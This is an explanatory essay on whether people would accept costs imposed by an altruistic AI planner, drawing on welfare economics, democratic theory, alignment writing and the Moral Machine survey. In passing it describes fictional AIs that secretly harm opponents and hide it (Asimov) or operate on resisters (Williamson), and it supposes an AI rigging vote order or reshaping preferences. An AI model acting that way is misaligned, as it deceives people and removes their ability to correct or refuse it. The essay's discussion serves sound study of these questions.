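# Would Societies Accept the Costs Imposed by an AI That Pursues Altruistic Aims?

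## The question, and what would count as acceptance

Governments often make decisions that help many people at the expense of a few. They close schools, tax fuel and build motorways through neighbourhoods, and the people who lose out sometimes put up with the policy and sometimes defeat it. If an AI system made such decisions for a benevolent purpose, people could likewise accept or resist them. Science fiction writers described this situation around 1950, and AI researchers have written about it since the early 2000s, but nobody has observed it because no AI system has governed a society.

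Suppose a city of one million people gives its health budget to an AI system and instructs it to prevent as many deaths as it can. The city council can still overrule the system. In its second year, the system closes a small, well-liked hospital in a district of 60,000 people. It estimates that longer ambulance journeys will cause five more deaths a year in the district, but that spending the money on stroke care and blood-pressure treatment elsewhere in the city will prevent twenty-five. These figures are invented, and the example assumes they are correct.

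The system in this example is a *goal-directed AI*, which chooses its actions by how far they advance an objective, rather than only answering requests. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI, traces this conception to the beginnings of the field, which has always measured a machine's intelligence by how well its actions serve its objectives. The system has an *altruistic objective*, saving lives, which is defined by the good of others rather than the wishes of its owner or user. The five deaths and the longer journeys are an *imposed cost*, a loss that falls on people who did not individually agree to bear it. The closure is also a case of *instrumental harm* because it harms some people in order to benefit more people, although some would say that a city that withdraws a service has merely stopped helping. Finally, the system shows *impartial beneficence*,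 which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, with no priority for oneself, one's family or one's country, so it counts a life in the district the same as a life across the river.

Most people do not weigh welfare so evenly. In Russell's two-person model, Alice's overall utility is her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's well-being. She is wholly selfish if the factor is zero and impartial between Bob and herself if it is one. If the district is Alice, the rest of the city is Bob, and only lives count, the closure changes the district's utility by −5 + 25*c*, where *c* is the caring factor. This is positive whenever *c* exceeds 0.2, so to go along with the closure, residents need only value a life elsewhere at more than a fifth of a life nearby. As Russell points out, the model leaves out any resentment at coming off worse than others, and that resentment may be most of what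 the council hears about.

The residents who gather outside the closed hospital may also be objecting to different things. Some may agree with every figure and still hold that a city owes each district an emergency department. This is a *value disagreement*, a difference over what is good or permissible that remains when people agree on the facts. Others may accept the closure but deny that a machine has the right to order it. They dispute its *legitimacy*, its standing to decide for others, as distinct from the quality of the decision. A complaint that nobody consulted the district concerns *procedural fairness*, the perceived fairness of the process behind a decision, including whether the people it affects had a hearing. And some residents may show *algorithm aversion*, distrusting the estimate because a computer produced it when they would have believed the same estimate from a health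 official with the same record or a worse one. A public meeting might satisfy the people who wanted a hearing, but it would do little for those who think the trade itself is wrong.

### Five senses of "accept"

The word covers at least five different responses to the closure, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

| Sense | In the hospital case | Evidence that can measure it |
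|---|---|---|
| Approving beforehand | Residents support the rule, or the closure, before it happens | Surveys; experiments with imagined cases |
| Complying | Patients travel to the next hospital and staff hand over the keys | Records of behaviour under real policies; experiments with real stakes |
| Tolerating without approval | Residents call the closure wrong but do not march, sue or campaign | Opinion polls read together with records of protest |
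| Not reversing the decision when able to | The council could reopen the hospital and leaves it shut | Votes, repeals and court cases; withdrawals of automated systems; experiments in which participants can change the rule |
| Endorsing later | Five years on, residents say that the closure was right | Surveys of the same population before and after |

*Acceptance*, when unqualified, means that people and institutions leave a decision in force when they could resist or reverse it. This is weaker than approval, but it is what a council would most need to know about before handing an AI the budget. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a small example of acceptance without full approval. He proposes an AI that learns human values statistically and acts on them for everybody, and he calls the design "collectivist and intrusive", at odds with his somewhat libertarian instincts.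 He accepts it because the libertarian alternative would set powerful AI systems in competition with one another, which he thinks may be dangerous.

Approval beforehand is the easiest of the five to measure and the furthest from the event. It can overstate acceptance, because a resident who tells a pollster that money should go where it saves the most lives has not yet lost a hospital. It can also understate acceptance if people dread a closure and then find the journey to the next hospital bearable. Compliance can mislead because people may have no practical alternative, as when a patient with chest pains goes to whichever hospital is open, whatever she thinks of the budget.

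It also matters whose acceptance a study measures. The district holds 6 per cent of the city's population, so a referendum could confirm the closure by a wide margin even if every voter in the district opposed it. Political institutions would then have accepted the closure on behalf of people who had not. Ordinary politics often works this way, and few people think that every burden needs the consent of everyone who bears it.

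All of this assumes that somebody can reverse the decision. Suppose the city's charter gives the system sole control of the budget and the council cannot overrule it. If the district goes quiet after some months of protest, that is not evidence of acceptance, because people who still reject the closure would behave the same way as people who have accepted it. The harder a decision is to reverse, the weaker the evidence of acceptance when nobody reverses it. Leaving the hospital shut for ten years is strong evidence if the council could reopen it by a simple vote. But if reopening would require a new building and staff who have long since moved away, the council may have left it shut only because of the expense.

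### From the humanoids to the household robot

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) is an early story about benevolent machines that nobody can refuse. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services free under a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They replace the police and the bank tellers, forbid anything that might endanger a person, and perform brain surgery on people who resist. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them and fails. After they operate on him, he remembers nothing of his former life and says he is happy. The humanoids do well by some of the measures in the table: people comply, nobody reverses their rule, and Sledge endorses it afterwards. Williamson's point is that later endorsement is worthless as evidence of acceptance when the system has obtained it by altering the person. Russell argues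 that this already happens in a mild form on social media, where an algorithm built to maximise clicks can succeed by changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the public does not know there is a decision to resist. Four Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions, and small errors in their work begin to damage people and companies with ties to an anti-Machine movement. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the rule that a robot may not injure a human being to cover humanity as a whole, and they harm a few opponents slightly so that they can go on guiding everyone else. They keep this secret to avoid anger and resistance. The case resembles the hospital closure, except that nobody announces the decision, and the public is calm only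 because it does not know. Calvin tells the horrified World Co-ordinator that human beings never controlled their future, because economic and environmental forces did. Even if she is right that people have lost nothing, they might not agree to the arrangement.

A designer has to specify the machines' objective, which a novelist can leave vague. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) faults Williamson's robots for protecting life and preventing pain while ignoring liberty and the other things that people love. He proposes that a very powerful AI should begin from what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together, because what people choose can differ from what they would want on reflection. His measure of "distance" is useful for the question of acceptance. A volition is at short distance if the person would readily agree with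 it once it was explained, at medium distance if agreement would take extended education and argument, and at long distance if the person could make no sense of it. The closure was at short distance from what the district's residents wanted if they come round after one public meeting, but much further away if only their grandchildren would see the point.

Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance, so if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He allows an AI to extrapolate further, but then the people alive at the start would probably find the outcome appalling. He asks whether the past should have "a veto over the future", and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, many of them horrified by changes that later generations prize. One safeguard he considers is a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded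 person who looks at the predicted outcome and gives a single yes or no. He leaves open whether a sound design would need one. Given these problems, anyone asking whether people would accept a cost also has to specify when they would judge it and how much argument they would have heard by then.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to extrapolated volition and used the term "perverse instantiation" for a failure in which a system meets its goal as worded, but in a way its designers never meant. An AI told to eliminate deaths from hospital infections could succeed by closing every hospital. Citizens who rebelled against that would be correcting a mistake, so their rebellion would be little evidence of whether they would make sacrifices for others. The closure of the district hospital is the harder case, because the system did what the council asked and the council may still dislike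 the consequences.

Russell moved the problem from government to the home. His character Harriet comes home after a long day without lunch and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Russell concludes that nobody would buy such a robot, so no company would build it and humanity would not benefit from it. He calls this the Somalia problem and suggests some possible solutions. The robot could have some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Society could compensate Harriet for its claim on Robbie's services. Robots could also coordinate so that they did not all go to Somalia at once, and Robbie might not need to go.

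Loyalty, however, imposes costs on other people. Suppose the robot gives Harriet's welfare a weight of *w* and everyone else's a weight of one. It stays at home only while *w* times the value of her dinner exceeds the good it could do abroad, so *w* has to be very large when lives are at stake there. But a robot with a *w* of 1,000 would also take 999 units of welfare from a neighbour to bring Harriet one. Russell himself rejects wholly loyal robots because they would steal, jump queues and exploit loopholes for their owners. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet brings back the same problem. He is less worried by it than Russell, because if nearly everyone had a robot, the robots would watch one another and discourage cheating. A reader replied beneath the review that an objective can treat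 departures from the status quo asymmetrically, so that harming a stranger counts for more than failing to help one. That asymmetry might keep Robbie honest, but in the city's budget system it could also prevent the system from ever closing a hospital.

Harriet can decline to buy the robot, whereas a resident who wants a different health budget has to go through the council, the courts or the ballot box. Russell's prediction therefore applies more directly to consumer products than to public institutions, and he offers no data for it. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) is just as confident about the public case. He writes, also without data, that no one would want to surrender sovereignty to an AI under United Nations control, since most communities demand decentralised and democratic government.

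According to Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, Russell wants a robot whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which starts out uncertain what they are and learns them by studying behaviour. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he argues that such uncertainty makes a machine more deferential. A budget system built this way would treat a crowd protesting outside the hospital as evidence about what people want, but it might still close the hospital if the preferences of the rest of the city outweighed those of the district. Russell also hopes that people who deal every day with purely altruistic machines may become more altruistic themselves. In his model, *c* would then rise, and residents who once fought the closure might come to endorse it. This change would be gentler than Sledge's surgery, but a researcher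 would still be unsure how much of the endorsement was the residents' own and how much came from the machine's influence.

### Two neighbouring questions, and why the evidence is indirect

The question of acceptance assumes a system that works as its builders intended, although whether anyone can build one is disputed. Yudkowsky expects that most careless attempts would kill people long before they produced anything as orderly as the humanoids. Özkural doubts that useful AI needs to be an autonomous agent at all. In practice, acceptance is hard to separate from doubts about whether the system works, because residents cannot check its arithmetic. Someone who does not believe the figure of twenty-five lives is rejecting a forecast, but a study will count her among the people who refuse to bear a cost for others unless it tells participants to take the facts as given.

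Acceptance also does not establish that a goal is morally right. An objective can sound altruistic and still be terrible. Russell recalls that Karl Popper proposed minimising human suffering as a public aim, and that the philosopher R. N. Smart replied that human extinction would achieve it best. Popular consent does not make a terrible objective right. Yudkowsky gives the example of slavery, which seemed normal to people who lived alongside it, and which many of the Americans of 1800 in his example would have refused to abolish. Because a society can tolerate a wrong and reject an improvement, finding that people would tolerate the hospital closure does not settle whether the city ought to close it.

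Nobody can observe the case itself, so every available kind of evidence lacks some part of it. People who answer surveys about AI lose nothing by their answers. Experiments can impose real losses for a choice, but these are usually small and last only minutes or weeks. Public policies have imposed large losses over many years on people who could organise against them, but the decision-makers were human officials whom voters could remove. Algorithms already in use have made decisions that changed people's lives, but only within narrow tasks that an authority had set for them. Moral and political theory doesn't measure acceptance in any of the five senses, but it can identify reasons for refusal that would remain even if the estimate of twenty-five lives were beyond doubt.

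## Why a policy that does more good can still be refused

In a made-up village of 100 people, heavy lorries use the main road. An AI system plans the local roads and aims to maximise the villagers' total well-being. It reroutes the lorries through the side streets. The 40 people who live on the main road gain 3 units of well-being each, and the 60 who live on the side streets lose 1 unit each. The gains come to 120 units and the losses to 60, so the village is 60 units better off overall, and everybody believes these figures. If the villagers vote on the change, and each votes in their own interest, it loses by 60 votes to 40.

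The system adds up gains and losses, but the vote gives a side-street resident's opposition the same weight as the support of her neighbour on the main road, who has three times as much at stake. Very little altruism would reverse the result. If a side-street resident gives each neighbour's welfare a weight of *c*, the caring factor in Russell's model, she values the change at −1 + 61*c*, because the other 99 people gain a net 61 units. This is positive once *c* passes about 0.016, so she would vote for the change if she cared about each neighbour even 2 per cent as much as herself. Voters who believe figures like these and still reject the policy either are close to indifferent about other people or object to something the figures leave out.

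### Paying the losers

The village could keep the change and share out the gains. If each of the 40 gainers pays 2 units into a fund, the fund holds 80 units, and each of the 60 losers receives about 1.33. The gainers then end 1 unit ahead and the losers about 0.33 ahead. Any payment between 1.5 and 3 units per gainer would leave everyone better off. Economists call a change that benefits some people and harms nobody a *Pareto improvement*. Feldman points out in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that such a change would get unanimous support.

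Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in the late 1930s. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever pay. The lorry decision passes this test even if nobody has paid into the fund. Kaldor thought whether to compensate the losers was a political question on which economists had no special authority. Governments use much the same reasoning in cost-benefit analysis, and an AI system that maximised total units would apply it to every decision.

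The blog post *Welfare economics* points out that a "potential" Pareto improvement does nothing for the losers if they are never compensated. In the village, the fund would turn a 60–40 defeat into a unanimous vote, but the possibility of a fund would change no votes. In *Harming Irreparably*, a critique of the Kaldor-Hicks test, DeMartino describes how economists used the test's reasoning to defend the rapid market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. He quotes the economist Jeffrey Sachs advising Polish legislators in 1989 to work out how much society could take and then go three times faster. According to DeMartino, the reformers moved fast so that they could finish before the losers organised. If an AI system did the same, a lack of protest would be poor evidence that people accepted its policy.

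Compensating people also requires knowing what they have lost, and side-street residents have a reason to exaggerate. If all 60 claimed a loss of 2 units, the fund would need the gainers' entire benefit of 120 units. An AI system might estimate the true losses better than a council could, but the residents would have to trust its estimate of how they feel.

### Losses that money does not repair

Suppose that the new route crosses the churchyard where the side-street families have buried their parents, and they turn down the 1.33 units. Perhaps the graves matter more to them than the system assumed. If each family member would need more than 2 units to make up for the loss, the change does no net good. In that case the system made a measurement error, and it can correct the figure and keep the lorries on their old route.

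But the families may refuse to name any price. A *sacred value* is one that people will not trade for money or other ordinary goods. Rights work in a similar way in moral theory. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes them as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that "resist aggregation". If the families have a right to undisturbed graves, the total gain to everyone else from disturbing them is irrelevant.

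The mathematics of compensation assumes what economists call *continuity*, which implies that for any loss, some finite amount of another good will make up for it. DeMartino contrasts this with a *lexicographic* ranking, which orders options the way a dictionary orders words. A villager with such a ranking first considers whether the graves are intact, and looks at the money only to break a tie. She prefers intact graves and no payment to disturbed graves and 1.33 units, or even a million. One such person among the 60 makes unanimous agreement impossible.

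People often risk things they call priceless for ordinary benefits. Parents who would never sell a child's life still drive the child to the shops, which carries a small risk of death. This is a good reason to doubt that many rankings are strictly lexicographic. It is a weaker reason to expect the families to take the money, because choosing a risk for oneself differs from having a planner impose a loss, and a person can accept small risks while refusing an outright sale.

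DeMartino also allows that an apology, recognition or a mark of respect may repair some losses that money cannot compensate for. When people refuse money but accept some other good, he suggests, they may be accepting an acknowledgement of the loss rather than compensation for it. The families might turn down a cheque but accept a public apology and a memorial garden of the same value. Other losses have no remedy, including the deaths in the hospital example from the previous section.

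Rights are hard to build into a system that maximises something. Gabriel notes that *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward, has the same structure as utilitarianism. A programmer might protect the churchyard by subtracting 500 units for any route that crosses it. That would stop the system from sending lorries over the graves for a gain of 120 units, but not for a gain of 501. A strict prohibition would avoid this, but Gabriel warns that the programmer must specify it fully in advance and that existing methods tend to respect such limits only approximately.

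### The same rule a hundred times

Without the churchyard, the side-street residents might put up with the lorries if they expected to gain overall from later decisions. Suppose the system makes 100 decisions about things like roads, drains and playgrounds. Each leaves 60 people 1 unit worse off and 40 people 3 units better off, with the losers picked at random each time. A villager who gains from *W* of the 100 decisions ends with 3*W* − (100 − *W*), or 4*W* − 100 units. On average *W* is 40, so she expects to end 60 units ahead. She ends behind only if she gains fewer than 25 times.

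| Number of decisions | Expected total for each person | Chance of ending behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 60% |
| 10 | +6 | 17% |
| 20 | +12 | 5% |
| 50 | +30 | 1.3% |
| 100 | +60 | 0.06% |

A villager has about a one in a thousand chance of being no better off after 100 decisions, including the chance of ending exactly level. All 100 villagers could reasonably vote for the rule beforehand, even though they would vote down each decision if they knew whether it would help or hurt them. The rule still does not protect everyone, since in a city of a million people with the same odds, about 560 would end up worse off.

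The economist Mitchell Polinsky made an argument of this kind in 1972. DeMartino considers it the best available defence of leaving losers uncompensated, because it claims that each person benefits in the long run, not merely that the total rises. The economist Deirdre McCloskey applies it to two centuries of economic growth. She asks whether people would rather be born into a society that banned every innovation that harmed anyone, and so stayed at $3 a day, or one that allowed innovation and reached $137 a day, perhaps with a safety net like Norway's.

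The villagers would also have to keep to the rule once decisions began to go against them. After ten decisions, about 17 of them would have lost more than they had gained. They would have no selfish reason to abandon the rule, since each still expects to gain 54 units from the remaining 90 decisions. But the 60 villagers who lose from each decision would want an exemption from it, and they have enough votes to get one. If the village can vote on each case separately, it may never get the gains from the rule. An AI system with a long mandate could keep the village to the rule, but only because the villagers would find it harder to reverse a decision they disliked.

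Polinsky's argument requires that no loss, or run of losses, be large enough to "bankrupt" a person and exclude her from later benefits, as happens when a patient dies on the longer ambulance journey. The losses must also fall on different people over time. Suppose that the lorries, the sewage works and the waste depot all go to the side streets, because land is cheaper there. After 100 decisions, the 60 side-street residents are each 100 units behind, and the 40 people on the main road are each 300 ahead. The total gain is 6,000 units, the same as when the losers were picked at random, so a system that considers only the total would rank the two patterns equally.

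In these decisions, a person comes out ahead on average only if she gains more than a quarter of the time. This makes a small permanent minority especially vulnerable. If the same 20 people lose every time, the other 80 share the remaining 40 losses and the 40 gains, and each of them expects a net gain of 100 units per decision. The 80 could approve the rule by 80 votes to 20 and keep it in force for years, while each of the 20 lost 100 units on every decision.

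Compensation after each decision would restore the bargain if money could make up for the losses. The system could also draw lots. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, uses the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for adding randomness to such systems. For the lorries, this could mean a lottery between two routes. If the better route yields a net gain of 60 units and the other yields 50, choosing by a fair coin would give the village 5 fewer units on average than always using the better route. A system that only maximised the total would count those 5 units as waste, but residents of the side streets might regard giving them up as a condition of taking part.

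### Majorities that go round in a circle

The villagers may also disagree about what is good or permissible. They have three options for the route across the churchyard: *Keep* the lorries on the main road, *Move* them without payment, or *Pay*, which means moving them and compensating the families. Suppose the village divides into three groups.

| Villagers | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Keep, Pay, Move | Nobody may disturb graves without the families' consent, but if it happens the families deserve payment |
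| 33 | Pay, Move, Keep | The village should do the most good and share the gains |
| 33 | Move, Keep, Pay | A sacrifice for one's neighbours is honourable, but selling the graves is shameful |

Keep beats Pay and Pay beats Move, each by 67 votes to 33, but Move beats Keep by 66 to 34. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Whichever option the village chooses, about two-thirds of its people would prefer a particular alternative. The outcome therefore depends on the order of voting. If the village first chooses between Keep and Pay and then puts the winner against Move, Move wins. If it first chooses between Pay and Move and then puts the winner against Keep, Keep wins. An AI system that set the order could get any of the three outcomes without changing anyone's vote.

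In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. He showed that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must give a consistent answer for any combination of rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. The order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person may dictate the result. Gabriel, quoting the economist Amartya Sen, calls these "very mild conditions of reasonableness".

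A points system produces a consistent ranking that no single voter dictates, but the order of two options can depend on whether a third is on the ballot. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1, Keep scores 101, Pay 100 and Move 99, which puts Keep above Move. But if the council withdrew Pay from the ballot, Move would beat Keep by 66 to 34.

Many sets of rankings produce no cycle, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that democracy is impossible or that every collective choice is arbitrary, as people sometimes think. In the village, if the third group came to rank Pay above Keep, Pay would beat both alternatives. The theorem also applies only to rules that work from rankings. An AI system that adds up units also uses the sizes of gains and losses, here a gain of 3 for the main-road residents and a loss of 1 for the side-street residents, so it can always produce a consistent order.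 But somebody has to decide how to compare one person's unit with another's, how many units a grave is worth, and whether the dead count at all. Gabriel doubts that methods for combining opinions can answer such questions.

### Whether knowing best is enough

The cycle would matter less if discussion could bring the three groups together, but the political philosopher John Rawls thought that in many cases it could not. People hold a variety of reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, which he called the "fact of reasonable pluralism". Gabriel applies this idea to AI, arguing that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building a powerful system around that theory would therefore impose one group's values on the rest. Surveys can measure how widely these beliefs differ, but Rawls claimed that the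 differences need not come from ignorance or bad faith.

The simplest reply is that good outcomes are enough. If moving the lorries does more good, then the people who want to stop it are mistaken, however many of them there are. A majority that votes to keep the lorries on the main road also harms others, because it leaves each of the 40 residents there 3 units worse off. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate about giving economists more political power, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that "because I know best" sounds like a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us".

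His opponent in the debate, the philosopher David Estlund, accepts that majorities boss people about too. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he names the step from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "therefore I should rule". *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his view, sets out the argument he rejects: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, people with that knowledge should rule, and so the elite should rule. Other democrats deny that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. Estlund is willing to grant both premises but rejects the claim that knowledge entitles people to rule.

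Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares political experts with doctors. Patients do well to follow a doctor's advice, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and expertise cannot provide one if citizens can reasonably doubt who the experts are. Estlund excludes objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who believe that their race should rule others, but he requires a justification to be acceptable from every other point of view, including some mistaken ones. He argues that even if the Pope knows God's will, it does not follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. On this view, an AI system could be right about every road in the village and still lack the authority to move the lorries.

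Estlund does not think a fair procedure is enough either. Tossing a coin treats everybody equally, yet few people would choose their laws that way. He wants a procedure that tends to get things right and that all qualified points of view can accept. His model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks the jury convicted an innocent person should not free the prisoner, because a proper trial has moral force even when the verdict is wrong. Likewise, a road-planning system that the villagers had adopted through such a procedure could, within limits, bind them even when it made a mistake.

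Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that, in Estlund's terms, a state is legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands create duties. The village could therefore be entitled to put up the new road signs, and residents could still block the road without doing anything wrong. Both concepts concern what people ought to do. They don't predict behaviour, since people often obey rulers who have no right to rule and resist some who do.

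Caplan replies that Estlund's test looks close to circular, because its result depends entirely on who counts as qualified. If a theorist may set aside the objections of racists, someone else may want to set aside the objections of people who reject sound economics or a reliable AI system's calculations. A critic can add that some reasonable people also doubt majority rule, so a strict version of the test might rule out every government.

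Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a different argument, by the philosopher Jason Brennan, that uninformed and irrational voters have no right to exercise power over others. Brennan does not claim that experts are entitled to rule, only that a government of the well-informed would be less unjust than universal suffrage. In the village, his argument might justify taking the vote away from people who had misread the figures, but not from a villager who understood every number and still would not have lorries driven over the graves.

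### Doing what people would want if they knew more

Perhaps the system should follow the villagers' extrapolated volition, meaning what they would choose with better information, rather than their votes. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't help him. Some of the votes against the lorries may also rest on a mistaken belief. A side-street resident who thinks she will lose from every decision might change her mind if she learned that the losers are picked at random and that she can expect to end up 60 units ahead.

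This approach is meant to do good without letting programmers decide what is moral for everyone else. In a 2010 report on Yudkowsky's proposal, Nick Tarleton presents it as an alternative to programming in any specific moral theory, because the system would work out what goals people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no larger a vote than anybody else. He also wants safeguards against their mistakes. If people would predictably object to an outcome later, the system should take that into account now. If they would not want their extrapolated wishes carried out at all, it should replace itself or shut down.

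His method of combining wishes gives more weight to strong, settled wishes than to those that show *muddle*, his term for self-contradiction, or *spread*, his term for how hard a person's future wishes are to predict. A firm, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore offset a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also set a higher standard for making something happen than for preventing it. Under these rules, ten villagers with a deep and considered attachment to the graves might stop the lorries. Later in the same essay, however, he decided to leave these rules out of the starting design because they could make it too hard to reach the agreement needed for large changes.

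Better information cannot remove every conflict. Gabriel recalls David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly well about means, and still have any goal, including a harmful one. The villagers who regard selling the graves as shameful have made no factual mistake for the system to correct. A designer could use a richer idea of reason that requires people to have worthwhile goals, but philosophers disagree about what that would involve, so the definition of a reasonable person would depend on the designer's own values. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem’s problem*, think that Gabriel dismisses idealised preferences too quickly and offer their own version. Any version still has to deal with cases where people's values do not converge.

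Villagers would also have trouble checking any result beyond Yudkowsky's short distance. A resident who votes no would have only the system's claim that a wiser version of herself would have voted yes. She may reasonably doubt that the system knows this, so Estlund's question applies again. If the system then persuades her, her agreement may be partly the system's doing.

### Principles that opponents could share

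Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the true moral theory. One option is what Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people defend them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they think they promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support are mostly prohibitions. Everyone in the village may agree that the system must not let anyone be assaulted, but that agreement doesn't help it decide where to send the lorries. Positive rights to goods and services would give it more guidance, but they have less support around the world.

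Agreement on wording can also hide disagreement. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially over what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented, so the overlap is weak evidence of what the people who would bear the burdens think.

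Rawls's *veil of ignorance* does not require existing agreement. He imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Suppose the villagers start out equally well off and must decide whether to allow the series of 100 decisions in which the side streets always lose. Behind the veil, nobody knows where she lives, so each villager has a 60 per cent chance of ending 100 units behind and a 40 per cent chance of ending 300 ahead. Her average result is +60, the same as when chance picked the losers afresh each time, so a person who looks only at averages would accept both arrangements. But Gabriel expects people behind the veil to oppose large gaps between winners and losers. Someone who holds a strong version of that view judges an AI system by what it does for the worst-off, and would refuse because the worst-off would end at −100 instead of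 staying at zero.

The veil of ignorance can show that an arrangement is unfair to people on the side streets, but real residents know which street they live on. A main-road resident may admit that she would have rejected the arrangement behind the veil and still vote for it. In Gabriel's remaining option, which is closer to ordinary politics, people use votes and public discussion to choose an AI system's basic rules and leave the details to the system.

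In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of fair processes. They object that two common aims, following the user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and too little weight to the need to justify its behaviour to those people. On this account, the road planner owes residents of the side streets a justification they could accept despite their different values, and the village's gain of 60 units would not by itself provide one.

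Current alignment techniques may not provide political legitimacy either. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three methods: collecting moral judgements from crowds, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written set of principles. They concluded that none makes a system's morally controversial answers politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree.

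*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) favours standards that nobody could reasonably reject, and suggests that where people cannot agree on any, it may be no great loss if each party runs its own AI system for its own goals. This would suit personal assistants, but the villagers all share the same roads and have to live with whichever route the lorries take.

Even people who all agree on a set of principles can disagree about how to apply them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles don't settle their own application, so somebody has to judge what they mean in each case. The villagers might all agree that the system should respect the dead and share its gains, but still disagree about whether a route respects the dead if it misses the graves by ten metres and families can hear the lorries during funerals.

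## How far populations disagree about what a benevolent AI should do

Rawls expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing about values, but he didn't try to measure how much. Psychologists have since tried, and AI companies have done so more recently. The surveys in this section ask people what is right, whereas most polls about AI ask whether people like or trust the technology. They cover whom a driverless car should spare, what people owe to strangers, and how a chatbot should answer a contested question. If populations gave much the same answers, an AI system could pursue an altruistic objective without first choosing whose values to follow.

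### Forty million answers about a crash

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

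Each group had between one and five characters, drawn from 20 types that included babies, doctors, criminals and pets. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. In every dilemma, the software randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each of the nine factors while averaging over the others.

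Each preference is the gap between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. In a dilemma where either the young or the old must die, the two probabilities add up to one, so visitors saved the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status, and cared little whether the car swerved or whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians.

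About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, although women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more than these groups did. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on the similarity of their nine scores. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories that France once governed. Respondents in the Eastern cluster showed a much weaker preference for the young than those elsewhere, and a weaker preference for people of high status. Respondents in the Southern cluster showed stronger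 preferences for both groups. They also strongly favoured women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

The map of clusters can make the world look more divided than it is. The researchers standardised the scores before sorting the countries, so they compared each country with the average country rather than with zero. A low Eastern score on age indicates a weaker preference for saving the young than elsewhere, not a preference for saving the old.

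The preference for saving more lives matters most here because saving more lives is the whole purpose of a system like the one that closed the hospital. The preference was strong worldwide, but stronger in individualistic cultures than in collectivistic ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because individualistic cultures emphasise the distinct value of each person, so each extra person counts. The two kinds of culture also differ in how much they favour the young, and the researchers warn that the split between them may be an important obstacle to a universal machine ethics.

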